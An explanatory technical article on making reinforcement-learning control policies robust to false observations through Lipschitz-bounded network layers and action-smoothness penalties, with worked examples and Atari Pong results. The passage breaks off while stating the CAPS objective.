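# Lipschitz bounds and action-smoothness penalties for control policies that must withstand false observations

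## Policies, false observations and the Lipschitz constant

A control policy is a function that takes a measurement of a system, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a video game, and returns an action. Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error. A program runs the policy, scores the outcome and adjusts the policy to raise the score. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and a well-documented weakness of such networks is that a tiny error in the measurement can change the action completely. Lipschitz bounds and action-smoothness penalties are two families of methods that address this weakness by limiting how fast the action may change.

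### The control loop

At time step t the system is in a state s_t, a list of numbers that describes it. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The policy π receives an observation of the state and returns an action u_t = π(s_t), which for the pendulum is a torque. The system then moves to its next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, w_t), where f describes the physics and w_t stands for outside disturbances such as a gust of wind.

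Every step also yields a reward r_t, a number the designer uses to express the goal. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained policies to swing a pendulum upright with the reward −(angle² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²). This reward reaches its maximum of zero when the pendulum is upright and still and no torque is applied.

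The return is the total reward over an episode, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. So a small loss that recurs at every step can cost a hundred times as much in return. (Notation varies: Barbara and colleagues write γ for the Lipschitz bound and ρ for the discount factor.)

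### False observations and physical pushes

An observation perturbation is an error v_t, of size at most ε, in the state that the policy observes. The policy acts on s_t + v_t, while the system moves on from the true state s_t. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting a formal model on which much later work builds. An adversary replaces the policy's observation of each state with a false one from a fixed set of neighbouring states. The paper's example is a car with a GPS error that plans a sensible route from the wrong position and hits a wall. The adversary represents the worst error that a sensor of given accuracy could produce, so the model applies even when there is no attacker.

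A push on the physical system enters through w_t and moves the system whatever the policy does, whereas a false observation does harm only through the action it provokes. A policy that always returns the same action is therefore immune to false observations, but it cannot correct for a push, because that requires a measurement. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best policy for true observations gets no reward once the adversary shuffles the observed states, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still collects some reward. Immunity is easy to achieve on its own but hard to combine with good performance.

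The simplest possible controller shows how the two kinds of trouble pull against each other. Take a cart on a rail at position x, with its target at 0, and let the policy u = −kx move it by u at each step, for some positive constant k. With an observation error v and a push w, the next position is

x_{t+1} = (1 − k)x_t − kv_t + w_t.

The policy multiplies the observation error by k but does not scale the push. Under a steady push w, the cart settles at a distance w/k from the target (for k between 0 and 2), so a larger k corrects the push better but also makes each action more sensitive to a false reading.

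### Constant, bound and local constant

For the cart, two observations that differ by some amount lead to actions that differ by exactly k times that amount. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so for u = −kx it is k. A Lipschitz bound L is any proven upper limit on that constant. If k = 2, both 2 and 50 are valid bounds. An observation error of size ε changes the action by at most Lε.

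Unlike the linear policy, a step policy, which pushes with full force +1 when x is below 0 and −1 otherwise, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two positions a distance δ apart on either side of zero give actions that differ by 2, so the ratio is 2/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. A steep ramp such as −20x, cut off at ±1, is a compromise. It has Lipschitz constant 20 and switches from +1 to −1 between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05. In general, a policy with Lipschitz bound L needs an input change of at least 2/L to go from +1 to −1.

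The ramp also shows why a global Lipschitz constant can mislead. At x = 0.5 the action is −1, and it stays −1 for every position nearby. The local Lipschitz constant, the same ratio taken only over inputs near a given state, is therefore 0 there. The global constant is still 20, so an engineer who relied on it would allow for an action error of 20ε where the true error is zero. A global bound has to cover the steepest part of the function, even if the system never visits those states.

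Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method or expects to find one. Engineers bound it from both sides. They prove an upper bound from the network's weights, and they find a lower bound by searching for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output change to input change. The usual quick proof of an upper bound multiplies together the largest stretch that each layer can produce, and the result can be far too high. For example, if one layer copies x into two units and the next subtracts the second unit from the first, the output is always zero, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. But each layer can stretch its input by √2, so the proof gives a bound of 2.

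A network's true Lipschitz constant lies between the proven bound and the largest ratio of output change to input change found by search. Only the proven bound is a guarantee. Tightness is the ratio found by search divided by the proven bound. Barbara and colleagues trained several kinds of network to play the video game Pong from screen images. Among the networks with a proven bound of 10, one design reached a ratio of 2.78 under search and another reached 6.90, for a tightness of 0.28 and 0.69, averaged over four training runs.

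### Measuring the size of an error

The size of an error in an observation with n components is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single component. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every component is off by ε, the ℓ∞ size is ε and the ℓ2 size is √(nε²) = ε√n, which is the largest ℓ2 size an error with ℓ∞ size ε can have.

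For small systems, the ℓ2 size of an observation error is at most a few times its ℓ∞ size. Zhang and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ error of 0.075 on the normalised observations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observation components, so the ℓ2 size is at most 0.25. For the simulated Humanoid, with 376 components, the ℓ2 size of the same error can reach 1.45. The ratio can be much larger for game images. A typical Atari policy receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the ratio can reach √28,224, which is 168. Changing every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 gives an error with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of 0.66.

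This matters whenever the bound and the error use different norms. An ℓ2 bound of L = 10 on those images limits the output change to 6.6 rather than 0.04. A change as large as 6.6 occurs only if the function is about equally sensitive to all the pixels, but without further knowledge of the function, the bound guarantees nothing tighter. One way to avoid this problem is to use the ℓ∞ norm from the start, as Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) do in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*.

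### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

An attack is a search for a harmful observation error within an allowed size. Finding one shows that the policy is vulnerable, but if the search fails, a better one may still succeed. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested a policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its average return was 4662 without attack and 4507 under an attack that looks for the largest change in the action at each step. The policy would have seemed robust if testing had stopped there, but its return fell to 336 under an attack that trains a second agent to find damaging directions, with errors of the same permitted size.

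A certificate is a proven statement that covers every error up to size ε, including untested ones. Nie and colleagues obtain one for policies that score each action on a short list and take the one with the highest score. The map from observation to action is a step function, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the scores can have one. In their network, an error of ℓ∞ size ε changes each score by at most ε. The best score can fall by ε and the runner-up can rise by ε, so the action stays the same if the margin between them exceeds 2ε. With scores of 3.0 and 2.4, every error smaller than 0.3 leaves the action unchanged.

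An agent can also perform well under attack without being certified. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent that kept the maximum score of 21 under attack, with errors of 1/255 per pixel, but the fraction of its actions that their verification method could certify was 0.0. This doesn't show that the agent is fragile, but it leaves the score under attack as the only evidence that it is robust. A certificate can also be true but vacuous. If actions range from −1 to 1, they can never differ by more than 2, so a bound of L = 300 with ε = 0.01, which proves that the action changes by at most 3, adds no information.

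### Why neural policies are fragile

The first demonstrations date from 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. In many cases an error of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more, and converting the image to an ordinary 8-bit format removes an error that small. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found policies easy to deceive. This is partly because small errors add up across many inputs. For a linear function with weights w_i, the worst error moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the output by ε times the sum of all |w_i|. With 28,224 inputs, weights of only 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the output changes by 0.28. Neural networks are often close to linear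 over surprisingly large regions, so the sum applies to them too.

The rest of the explanation is that training maximizes the return under true observations, with no penalty for steepness. A steep policy is sometimes even optimal. In the pendulum task, the unconstrained policy's torque flips sign across sharp boundaries, which is optimal as long as the measurements are exact. However, a measurement error with an ℓ2 norm of 0.11 was enough to stop that policy from holding the pendulum up.

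The problem persists with newer training methods. Li and colleagues report that the return of standard PPO on Hopper drops from 3081 to 79 under the strongest of six attacks. But not every policy is fragile. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, averages the return over error sizes from 0 to 0.05 and divides it by the return without attack. A LunarLander agent, which has to land a small spacecraft, scored 0.59 under one attack, whereas no undefended highway-driving agent scored below 0.96. One of the driving agents scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which would also happen if its action barely depended on its observation. Some defences did more damage than any attack. A detector that replaces suspicious observations lowered another driving agent's score from 1.00 to about 0.16. The benchmark covers six trained agents in two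 simple environments, so it shows that fragility varies but not how common it is.

### Two remedies and three possible guarantees

One remedy is to build the network from layers that guarantee a stated Lipschitz bound L for the whole function, whatever weights training produces. The other is to keep the architecture and add a term to the training objective that penalizes abrupt changes of action, as CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness) does. This penalty encourages smoothness on the states that occur in training, but it does not by itself guarantee any bound L.

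A proven Lipschitz constant L guarantees that an observation error of size ε changes the action by at most Lε. People who operate a machine usually care about the return or about whether the machine stays stable, and this bound guarantees neither without further assumptions. For example, suppose the cart starts on its target, with reward −|x| and γ = 0.99. The worst observation error of size ε reduces the return by 99ε when k = 1 and by about 91ε when k = 0.1. The smaller k cuts the Lipschitz constant and the immediate effect of an error on the action tenfold, but it cuts the loss of return by only 8%, because the small wrong actions add up until the cart sits ε away from its target.

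The harm from a false observation also depends on where it occurs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain the agent can lose nearly all of its observation and recover, but on the bridge the same loss is fatal, even though a bound on the action is the same in both places.

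Stability depends on both the policy and the physics. Without any error, the cart follows x_{t+1} = (1 − k)x_t, so it approaches the target only if k is between 0 and 2. At k = 2.5, each step takes it past the target to 1.5 times its previous distance. At k = 0, the policy is as smooth as possible, but the cart stays where it is instead of returning to the target.

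## Networks built to obey a Lipschitz bound

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable, but the constant of each layer can be computed exactly. The simplest way to guarantee a bound L for a policy is therefore to bound each layer separately and combine the bounds.

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. Because b cancels in the difference between two outputs, the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. It equals the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This norm is also the largest singular value of W. An activation function changes each number separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh squeezes every number between −1 and 1. Neither has a slope above 1, so neither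 can increase the distance between two inputs.

### The product bound

Suppose two observations differ by a vector of length ε. After the first linear layer the difference is at most ‖W₁‖ε long. The activation leaves it no longer than that, the second linear layer multiplies it by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on. A network with K linear layers therefore has the Lipschitz bound

L = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

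This product bound is the quick but often loose one from section 1, and its error can grow rapidly with depth. Let W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 2). Both matrices have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W₁ doubles the first component of its input and multiplies the second by 0.1, while W₂ does the reverse. The true constant is therefore at most 0.2, and the bound is at least 20 times too high. For three such pairs in a row, the product bound is 64 and the true constant is at most 0.008.

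Prach and Lampert (2022) give the general reason in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. A layer's spectral norm depends only on the direction the layer stretches most, and these directions rarely line up across successive layers, especially with activations in between.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, can raise a network's Lipschitz bound. If a layer g has constant 1, x + g(x) can have constant 2, so ten such blocks in a row have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1024. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) suggests a weighted average of x and g(x) instead of the sum, which keeps the bound at 1.

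### Spectral normalization step by step

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) turned the product bound into a training method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. To stabilize the training of networks that generate images, they divided every weight matrix in one of the networks by its spectral norm. Every factor in the product is then 1, so the whole network has the bound L = 1. Multiplying its output by 10 raises the bound to 10.

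Exact computation of the spectral norm at every training step would be slow for large matrices, so the method estimates it by power iteration:

1. Keep a vector u of length 1 for each layer, random at the start of training.
2. Compute Wᵀu, scale the result to length 1 and call it v.
3. Compute Wv. Its length s is the estimate of ‖W‖. Scale Wv to length 1 and store it as the new u.
4. Run the network with W/s in place of W, and let the training algorithm update W as usual.

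Each repetition of steps 2 and 3 turns v closer to the direction that W stretches most. W changes only slightly between updates, so Miyato and colleagues reused the old u and found that one round of these steps per update was enough.

One round of power iteration may be enough for training, but it does not certify the bound. Since v has length 1, the length of Wv cannot exceed ‖W‖, so power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. For example, if W = diag(2, 1) and the starting vector is u = (0.6, 0.8), the first round gives an estimate of 1.754 instead of 2, so the "normalized" layer has a spectral norm of 2/1.754 = 1.14. The spectral norms of five such layers multiply to 1.93, where the designer expects 1. The second round gives 1.980 and the third 1.999, but convergence is much slower when the two largest singular values are close. Miyato and colleagues measured a network with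 seven convolutional layers and found that the norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, but two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) notes that the power iteration estimate is not an upper bound, although five rounds are usually accurate enough in practice. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) uses 100 rounds before certification. For a control policy with a few hundred units per layer, it is simpler to compute the exact singular values of the final weight matrices after training, which takes well under a second. The product of each matrix's largest singular value is a valid bound.

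Large layers need a method that approaches the norm from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) gives one. It repeatedly replaces a matrix G with GᵀG, which squares the singular values and so makes the largest dominate. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after t steps the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For diag(2, 1) the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. In the paper's tests, the method reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

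Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, introduce another error. Miyato and colleagues flatten the grid into an ordinary matrix and normalize it by its spectral norm, which can differ from the norm of the convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 grid with every weight equal to 1/3 flattens to a row of nine numbers with norm 1, so spectral normalization leaves it unchanged. But on a uniformly grey image, the convolution adds nine copies of the same brightness times 1/3, which triples the image. Three such layers can stretch their input 27 times while the supposed bound is 1. This did no harm in image generation, where nobody relied on the exact bound, but a policy's safety certificate must be based on the norm of the convolution itself.

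Even with exact norms, spectral normalization fixes only the largest singular value of each matrix at 1, and the others can be much smaller. If each of five layers halves a component of the signal, that component ends up at 1/32 of its original size. Prach and Lampert describe how the signal shrinks in the forward pass and the gradients needed for training shrink in the backward pass. The resulting network is usually much flatter than its bound allows.

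### Orthogonal and almost-orthogonal layers

The shrinking stops if all singular values equal 1. A square matrix with that property is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer comes close to this at little cost. It starts from any matrix P and uses W = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

D_ii = (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2).

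Each column of P is divided by the square root of the sum of its absolute inner products with all the columns, itself included. (Barbara and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would enlarge large columns instead of shrinking them.) The proof that ‖W‖ is at most 1 starts from the squared length of Wv, which is a sum of terms that each contain a product of two components of Dv. Replacing each product by half the sum of the two components' squares can only increase the total, and the factors in D then cancel exactly, leaving the squared length of v.

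For example, if P has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, so the columns are divided by √2 and √3. The result has singular values 1 and 0.41. If the columns of P are at right angles, all the singular values of the result equal 1. The method needs no iteration, and it adds no computation when the policy runs, because D can be multiplied into P once training ends. Training also tends to push the columns towards right angles, because matrices whose columns are not at right angles reduce the range of outputs that the network can produce.

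The Cayley layer makes the matrix exactly orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter take an arbitrary square matrix P, form A = P − Pᵀ, and set

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of W is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and multiplying the two gives I. The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are purely imaginary, so I + A never has an eigenvalue of zero. In two dimensions A has a single free number a, and W is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). The value a = 0 gives no rotation and a = 1 gives a quarter turn. A half turn would need an infinite a, and in general the formula misses orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue. Trockman and Kolter could add some of these with a fixed matrix of sign changes, but this did not improve their results.

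For convolutions, the method applies the formula after a Fourier transform, which splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency. An 84 × 84 image gives 7,056 of these matrices, each as wide as the number of channels, and inverting them makes the layer considerably slower than a plain convolution. The method also treats the image as if its opposite edges touched, and it does not work directly for convolutions that skip pixels to shrink the image, because that step has no inverse.

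Orthogonal layers remove the looseness within each linear layer but not between layers. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) trained small networks with a proven bound of 1 to imitate a square wave, whose jumps between 0 and 1 push the network to be as steep as the bound allows. Each orthogonal layer on its own was at least 99% tight, but the whole network reached only 74% of its bound. The activations cause this gap, because the product bound assumes each one can pass every vector through at full length and does not account for which components it suppressed.

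### A bound for the whole network at once

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the product with a single condition on all the weights together. The condition also uses the fact that the slope of activations such as ReLU and tanh is never negative, as well as never above 1. If the input of hidden unit i changes by p_i and its output by q_i, then q_i lies between 0 and p_i, so q_i(p_i − q_i) ≥ 0.

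For a network with one hidden layer, let d be the change in the observation, so that p = W₁d and the output changes by W₂q. Suppose somebody finds non-negative numbers λ_i for which

L²‖d‖² − ‖W₂q‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i q_i(p_i − q_i)

holds for every pair of vectors d and q. For a real activation the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side is not negative either. This means that the output changes by at most L‖d‖, and L is a valid bound. The inequality holds for all d and q exactly when a certain matrix, which depends on the weights, the λ_i and L², has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest L is then a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

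For W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 2), the inequality holds with λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 4 and L = 0.2, because the left side minus the right side equals (0.2d₁ − 0.1q₁)² + (0.2d₂ − 2q₂)², which is never negative. The program therefore finds a bound of 0.2, compared with the product bound of 4.

The condition still ignores the constants b. In the earlier example, one layer copies x into two units and the next subtracts one unit from the other, so the output is always zero. The product bound is 2, and the semidefinite program gives 1. The program can't give a smaller bound because the same weights, with different constants in the two units, can produce a function such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose slope reaches 1.

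Implementations should use only one multiplier λ_i per unit. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with multipliers for pairs of units, which they believed to be tighter, but Wang and Manchester report that this claim is false. Another group published a counterexample, and a 2020 paper by Wang, Manchester and a colleague explained the error in the proof. Results from the version with pairs therefore do not certify a Lipschitz bound.

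The program's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the program's bound as the least conservative that software can compute in polynomial time, but says it scales far worse than the product of norms, even after several attempts to split the problem into smaller pieces. Checking a small control policy once, after training, is feasible. Enforcing the condition during training is harder, and Wang and Manchester say that doing so already becomes a major bottleneck at about 1,000 units.

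Their Sandwich layer avoids this cost by building the condition into the formula for the weights. One layer computes

g(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b),

where σ is the activation, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. A version of the Cayley formula produces A and B from unrestricted numbers, and an exponential keeps the entries of Ψ positive. Training can therefore change every parameter freely, and the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever values it reaches.

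To prove the bound, let the input change by d and the activation's output by q, and write w = BᵀΨq. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared change in the layer's output is 2‖Ψq‖² − 2‖w‖². The slope rule, with each unit weighted by the square of its entry in Ψ, gives ‖Ψq‖² ≤ √2 w·d. The squared output change is therefore at most 2√2 w·d − 2‖w‖², which equals ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2w‖² and so never exceeds ‖d‖².

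With a single unit and A = B = 1/√2, the layer reduces to ψσ(x/ψ + b). If ψ = 0.1, the input weight is 10 and the output weight is 0.1, so an individual weight can be well above 1 without affecting the bound. To obtain a network with the bound L, the designer stacks these layers and multiplies both the input and the output by √L. Wang and Manchester prove that a network can be written in this form if and only if it satisfies the semidefinite condition for L with one multiplier per unit.

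In the square-wave test with a bound of 1, the Sandwich network was 99.9% tight, although the product of its layers' spectral norms was 65.9. At a bound of 10, it was 94% tight, compared with 65% for orthogonal layers and 48% for AOL layers. Small Sandwich networks also trained about as fast as the others on a standard image-classification task, taking 19 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 20 for orthogonal networks and 18 for AOL.

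### Four kinds of layer on Atari Pong

Barbara and colleagues tested on Pong whether these differences matter for a policy. They trained the policies with PPO, using spectral normalization, AOL, Cayley and Sandwich layers. For each kind of layer they set the proven bound to 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100, and trained four policies from different random starting weights. They also trained a plain convolutional network with no bound. Scores range from −21 to 21. The table gives the average score without attack, with the tightness in brackets.

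| Layer | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | −20.2 (0.23) | −19.4 (0.28) | −18.7 (0.30) | 1.2 (0.41) | 14.8 (0.42) |
| AOL | −18.9 (0.28) | −16.9 (0.30) | −9.3 (0.38) | 1.3 (0.26) | 8.9 (0.17) |
| Cayley | 13.6 (0.91) | 17.8 (0.90) | 20.0 (0.83) | 20.6 (0.58) | 20.4 (0.47) |
| Sandwich | 17.5 (0.83) | 19.5 (0.69) | 20.2 (0.62) | 20.6 (0.47) | 20.2 (0.43) |

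The plain network scored 20.1, and a gradient-based search found that its output could change by 738 times as much as its input. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 738, about 100 times the ratio of 6.9 that the same search found for the Sandwich policies with a bound of 10. Those policies scored only 0.6 points lower.

Barbara and colleagues suggest that spectral normalization and AOL confine training to a small set of very smooth functions, none of which plays well. But smoothness alone cannot be the explanation. At L = 20 the spectrally normalized policies had a measured ratio of 6.05 and lost almost every point, while the Sandwich policies were smoother, with a ratio of 4.16, and won comfortably. The experiment does not show whether networks with spectral normalization cannot represent good policies that smooth or do not find them in the available training time. All the networks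 used training settings that earlier work had chosen for plain networks, and even at L = 100 the policies with spectral normalization or AOL layers learned extremely slowly.

The robustness tests measured the smallest attack that pushed a policy's average score below zero. For ℓ2 attacks, this size was 19.5 for the plain network and 154 for the Cayley policies with L = 10, while the Sandwich policies with L = 10 still won at 200. For ℓ∞ attacks, it was 0.38 for the plain network, 1.59 for the Cayley policies and 2.08 for the Sandwich policies. These figures only make sense if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the best policies survived a worst-case change of about two levels in every pixel. Random noise had to reach 35.0 to beat the Sandwich policies and 18.7 to beat the plain network. Lowering the bound to 5 made the Sandwich policies slightly weaker on every measure, possibly because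 they had not finished training.

At L = 10, the Cayley policies had a tighter bound than the Sandwich policies (0.90 against 0.69) but were less robust, so a tighter bound does not by itself make a layer better. Policies with the same measured ratio also differed in robustness. At L = 100, the spectrally normalized and Sandwich policies both reached a ratio of about 42, but an ℓ2 attack of 21.3 was enough to beat the spectrally normalized policies, while the Sandwich policies took 43.3. Part of that gap is probably due to the measure, since the spectrally normalized policies started with a lower score (14.8 against 20.2) and needed less disruption to fall below zero.

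The results come from one game and four training runs per setting, and two of the three researchers invented the Sandwich layer. The attacks also search for the largest change in the network's output at each step, not the most damaging sequence of errors, and learned attacks can be much worse (section 1). Even so, the difference between spectral normalization and Cayley layers is very large, with average scores of −18.7 and 20.0 at L = 20. If a policy fails when trained using spectral normalization with a small bound, that does not show that the bound itself was too strict.

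### Larger networks and policies with memory

A feedforward policy acts only on its current observation, so an error at one moment affects one action. A recurrent policy also keeps an internal state that carries information from earlier observations. This state helps when a sensor is noisy or velocity has to be inferred from positions, but it also lets one false observation affect many later actions, so the bound must cover whole sequences.

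*R2DN* (2025) constructs deep recurrent networks with such a bound, again from parameters that training can change freely. The networks are also contracting, which means that the influence of the starting state dies away exponentially. Their Lipschitz bound L applies to whole sequences. If two copies of a network start in the same state, the square root of the summed squared differences between their outputs is at most L times the same quantity for their inputs.

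This bound guarantees less about any single action than a bound on a feedforward policy does. Suppose every observation in a run of 100 steps has an error of size ε. The total input error is then √(100ε²) = 10ε, so the bound allows a total output difference of 10Lε. In principle, all of that difference could fall on a single action, whereas a feedforward policy's action could be off by at most Lε. The contraction property makes old errors fade, but L does not specify how fast, and the designer needs that rate to get a tighter bound on a single action.

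*R2DN* builds on the recurrent equilibrium network, an earlier design that can represent deep feedforward networks and all stable linear systems. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses recurrent equilibrium networks to control a fast-flying drone, aiming to keep it stable when its physical model is slightly wrong. A recurrent equilibrium network must solve an equation for its hidden values at each time step, which adds computation that a feedforward policy avoids.

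For large feedforward networks, the methods that take little compute to estimate a Lipschitz constant are still often not the ones that give trustworthy estimates. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers techniques ranging from statistical sampling to convex programs that give a provable bound. A sampled estimate can help compare two policies, but like the search in the Pong experiment, it gives no upper bound.

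### Scaling steps that change the bound

A policy can violate a Lipschitz bound that its network satisfies, because the policy also includes any processing of the observation before the network and of the action after it.

Training code for robots commonly subtracts a running average from each component of the observation and divides by its running standard deviation, so that all components have a similar scale. If one component has a standard deviation of 0.01, this step multiplies any change in it by 100. A network with L = 5 then gives a policy with a bound of 500. If actions lie between −1 and 1, this bound allows an error of 0.004 in that component to reverse the action completely. In general, normalization multiplies L by one over the smallest standard deviation, and this factor changes whenever training updates the statistics.

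There is no contradiction if the designer measures errors in the same normalized units, as Zhang and colleagues do when they allow an error of 0.075 on Hopper. But for a component with a standard deviation of 0.01, that error is only 0.00075 in the sensor's own units, so a certified error that looks large may be smaller than the sensor's real inaccuracy. Dividing by ranges the designer fixes in advance makes the conversion explicit and keeps it constant.

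The same problem arises in experiments on image classifiers. Wang and Manchester kept the input normalization when measuring accuracy under attack but removed it when measuring certified accuracy. In the certified tests they also normalized the last layer, and they note that the combined network may then exceed its nominal bound.

Another solution is to treat the scaling as an extra layer with a diagonal weight matrix and include its norm in the product. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) does this for batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. It reports that power iteration can settle on a vector with a single non-zero component. A diagonal matrix only rescales such a vector, so the estimate stays with that component even if the diagonal entry for another component later becomes larger. The paper adds a little noise to the vector at each step to prevent this. A purely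 diagonal matrix does not need iteration, since its exact norm is its largest absolute entry.

Operations applied to the action after the network also count toward the bound. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the bound of a policy as the product of its layers' bounds and the Lipschitz constant of its final activation. A final tanh has a constant of 1, so it leaves the bound unchanged. But if the network's output lies between −1 and 1 and the software multiplies it by a maximum torque of 40 newton-metres, a bound of 5 becomes 200 newton-metres per unit of observation. The bound is the same relative to the motor's range, but an engineer who wants to prove that the robot remains stable has to use 200, because the robot's motion depends on the torque itself.

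A reinforcement learning paper that uses spectral normalization may provide no Lipschitz bound for the policy. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to the network that estimates the value of each action, which strongly improves performance. Based on its comparisons, the paper attributes the gain mainly to a change in training that resembles a well-chosen step-size schedule, not to a smoother function. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports that normalizing only some of the layers is enough for an agent to match Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to reinforcement learning. Changing only the optimization algorithm, with the network unchanged, recovered the benefit and sometimes exceeded it.

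Normalizing only some layers does not limit the product of the layer norms. If one of three layers has norm 1 and the other two have norm 8, the bound is 64, and the norms of the two unnormalized layers can still grow during further training. In methods that train a separate policy network, normalizing the value network does not bound how sharply the actions change with the observations, because the value network is not part of the controller after training.

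## Penalties that make actions change gradually

Action-smoothness penalties discourage abrupt actions during training without restricting the network's layers. Engineers adopted these penalties mainly to protect hardware. A policy that scores well in simulation often sends rapidly alternating commands to a real robot's motors, which wastes power, overheats the motors and wears out the joints.

### Why trained controllers oscillate

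*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the oscillation on a task simple enough to solve by hand. A position c has to follow a goal g. The policy observes the error s_t = g_t − c_t and returns a number u_t, which the environment adds to the position. The ideal action is u_t = s_t, which closes the gap in one step. This policy is a linear function of the observation with Lipschitz constant 1.

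Instead, the agents learned to act almost like a switch, making a large push towards the goal whatever the size of the error. Suppose every push has size 1 and the error is 0.3. The first push overshoots the goal and leaves an error of −0.7. The next brings the error back to 0.3, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The task has no noise or complicated physics, so neither can be the cause of the oscillation.

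Mysore and colleagues suspect that the agents learn to oscillate early in training and then get stuck, because no small change to the network improves the result. They also found that policies acting much faster than the system can respond are more prone to oscillate. A slow system averages out rapid reversals, so in simulation these reversals reduce the reward only slightly.

On other tasks, switching is optimal. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) connects switching to minimum-time problems, where the provably best control often uses only the extreme actions. For example, the fastest way for a car to cover a distance and stop is to accelerate fully and then brake fully. The paper found that policies restricted to extreme actions were competitive on standard benchmarks, so the benchmark reward does little to discourage switching. Simulators add to the problem because their motors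 can produce any torque instantly, which real motors can't.

A smoothness penalty can raise the return on one task and lower it on another. If the agent switches abruptly between actions only because training got stuck, the penalty may help it find a better policy. If abrupt switching is optimal, a smoother policy earns a lower return.

### The two terms of CAPS

CAPS subtracts two penalties from J, the objective that the reinforcement-learning algorithm already maximizes:

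J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖, with s̄_t drawn from a normal distribution around s_t.

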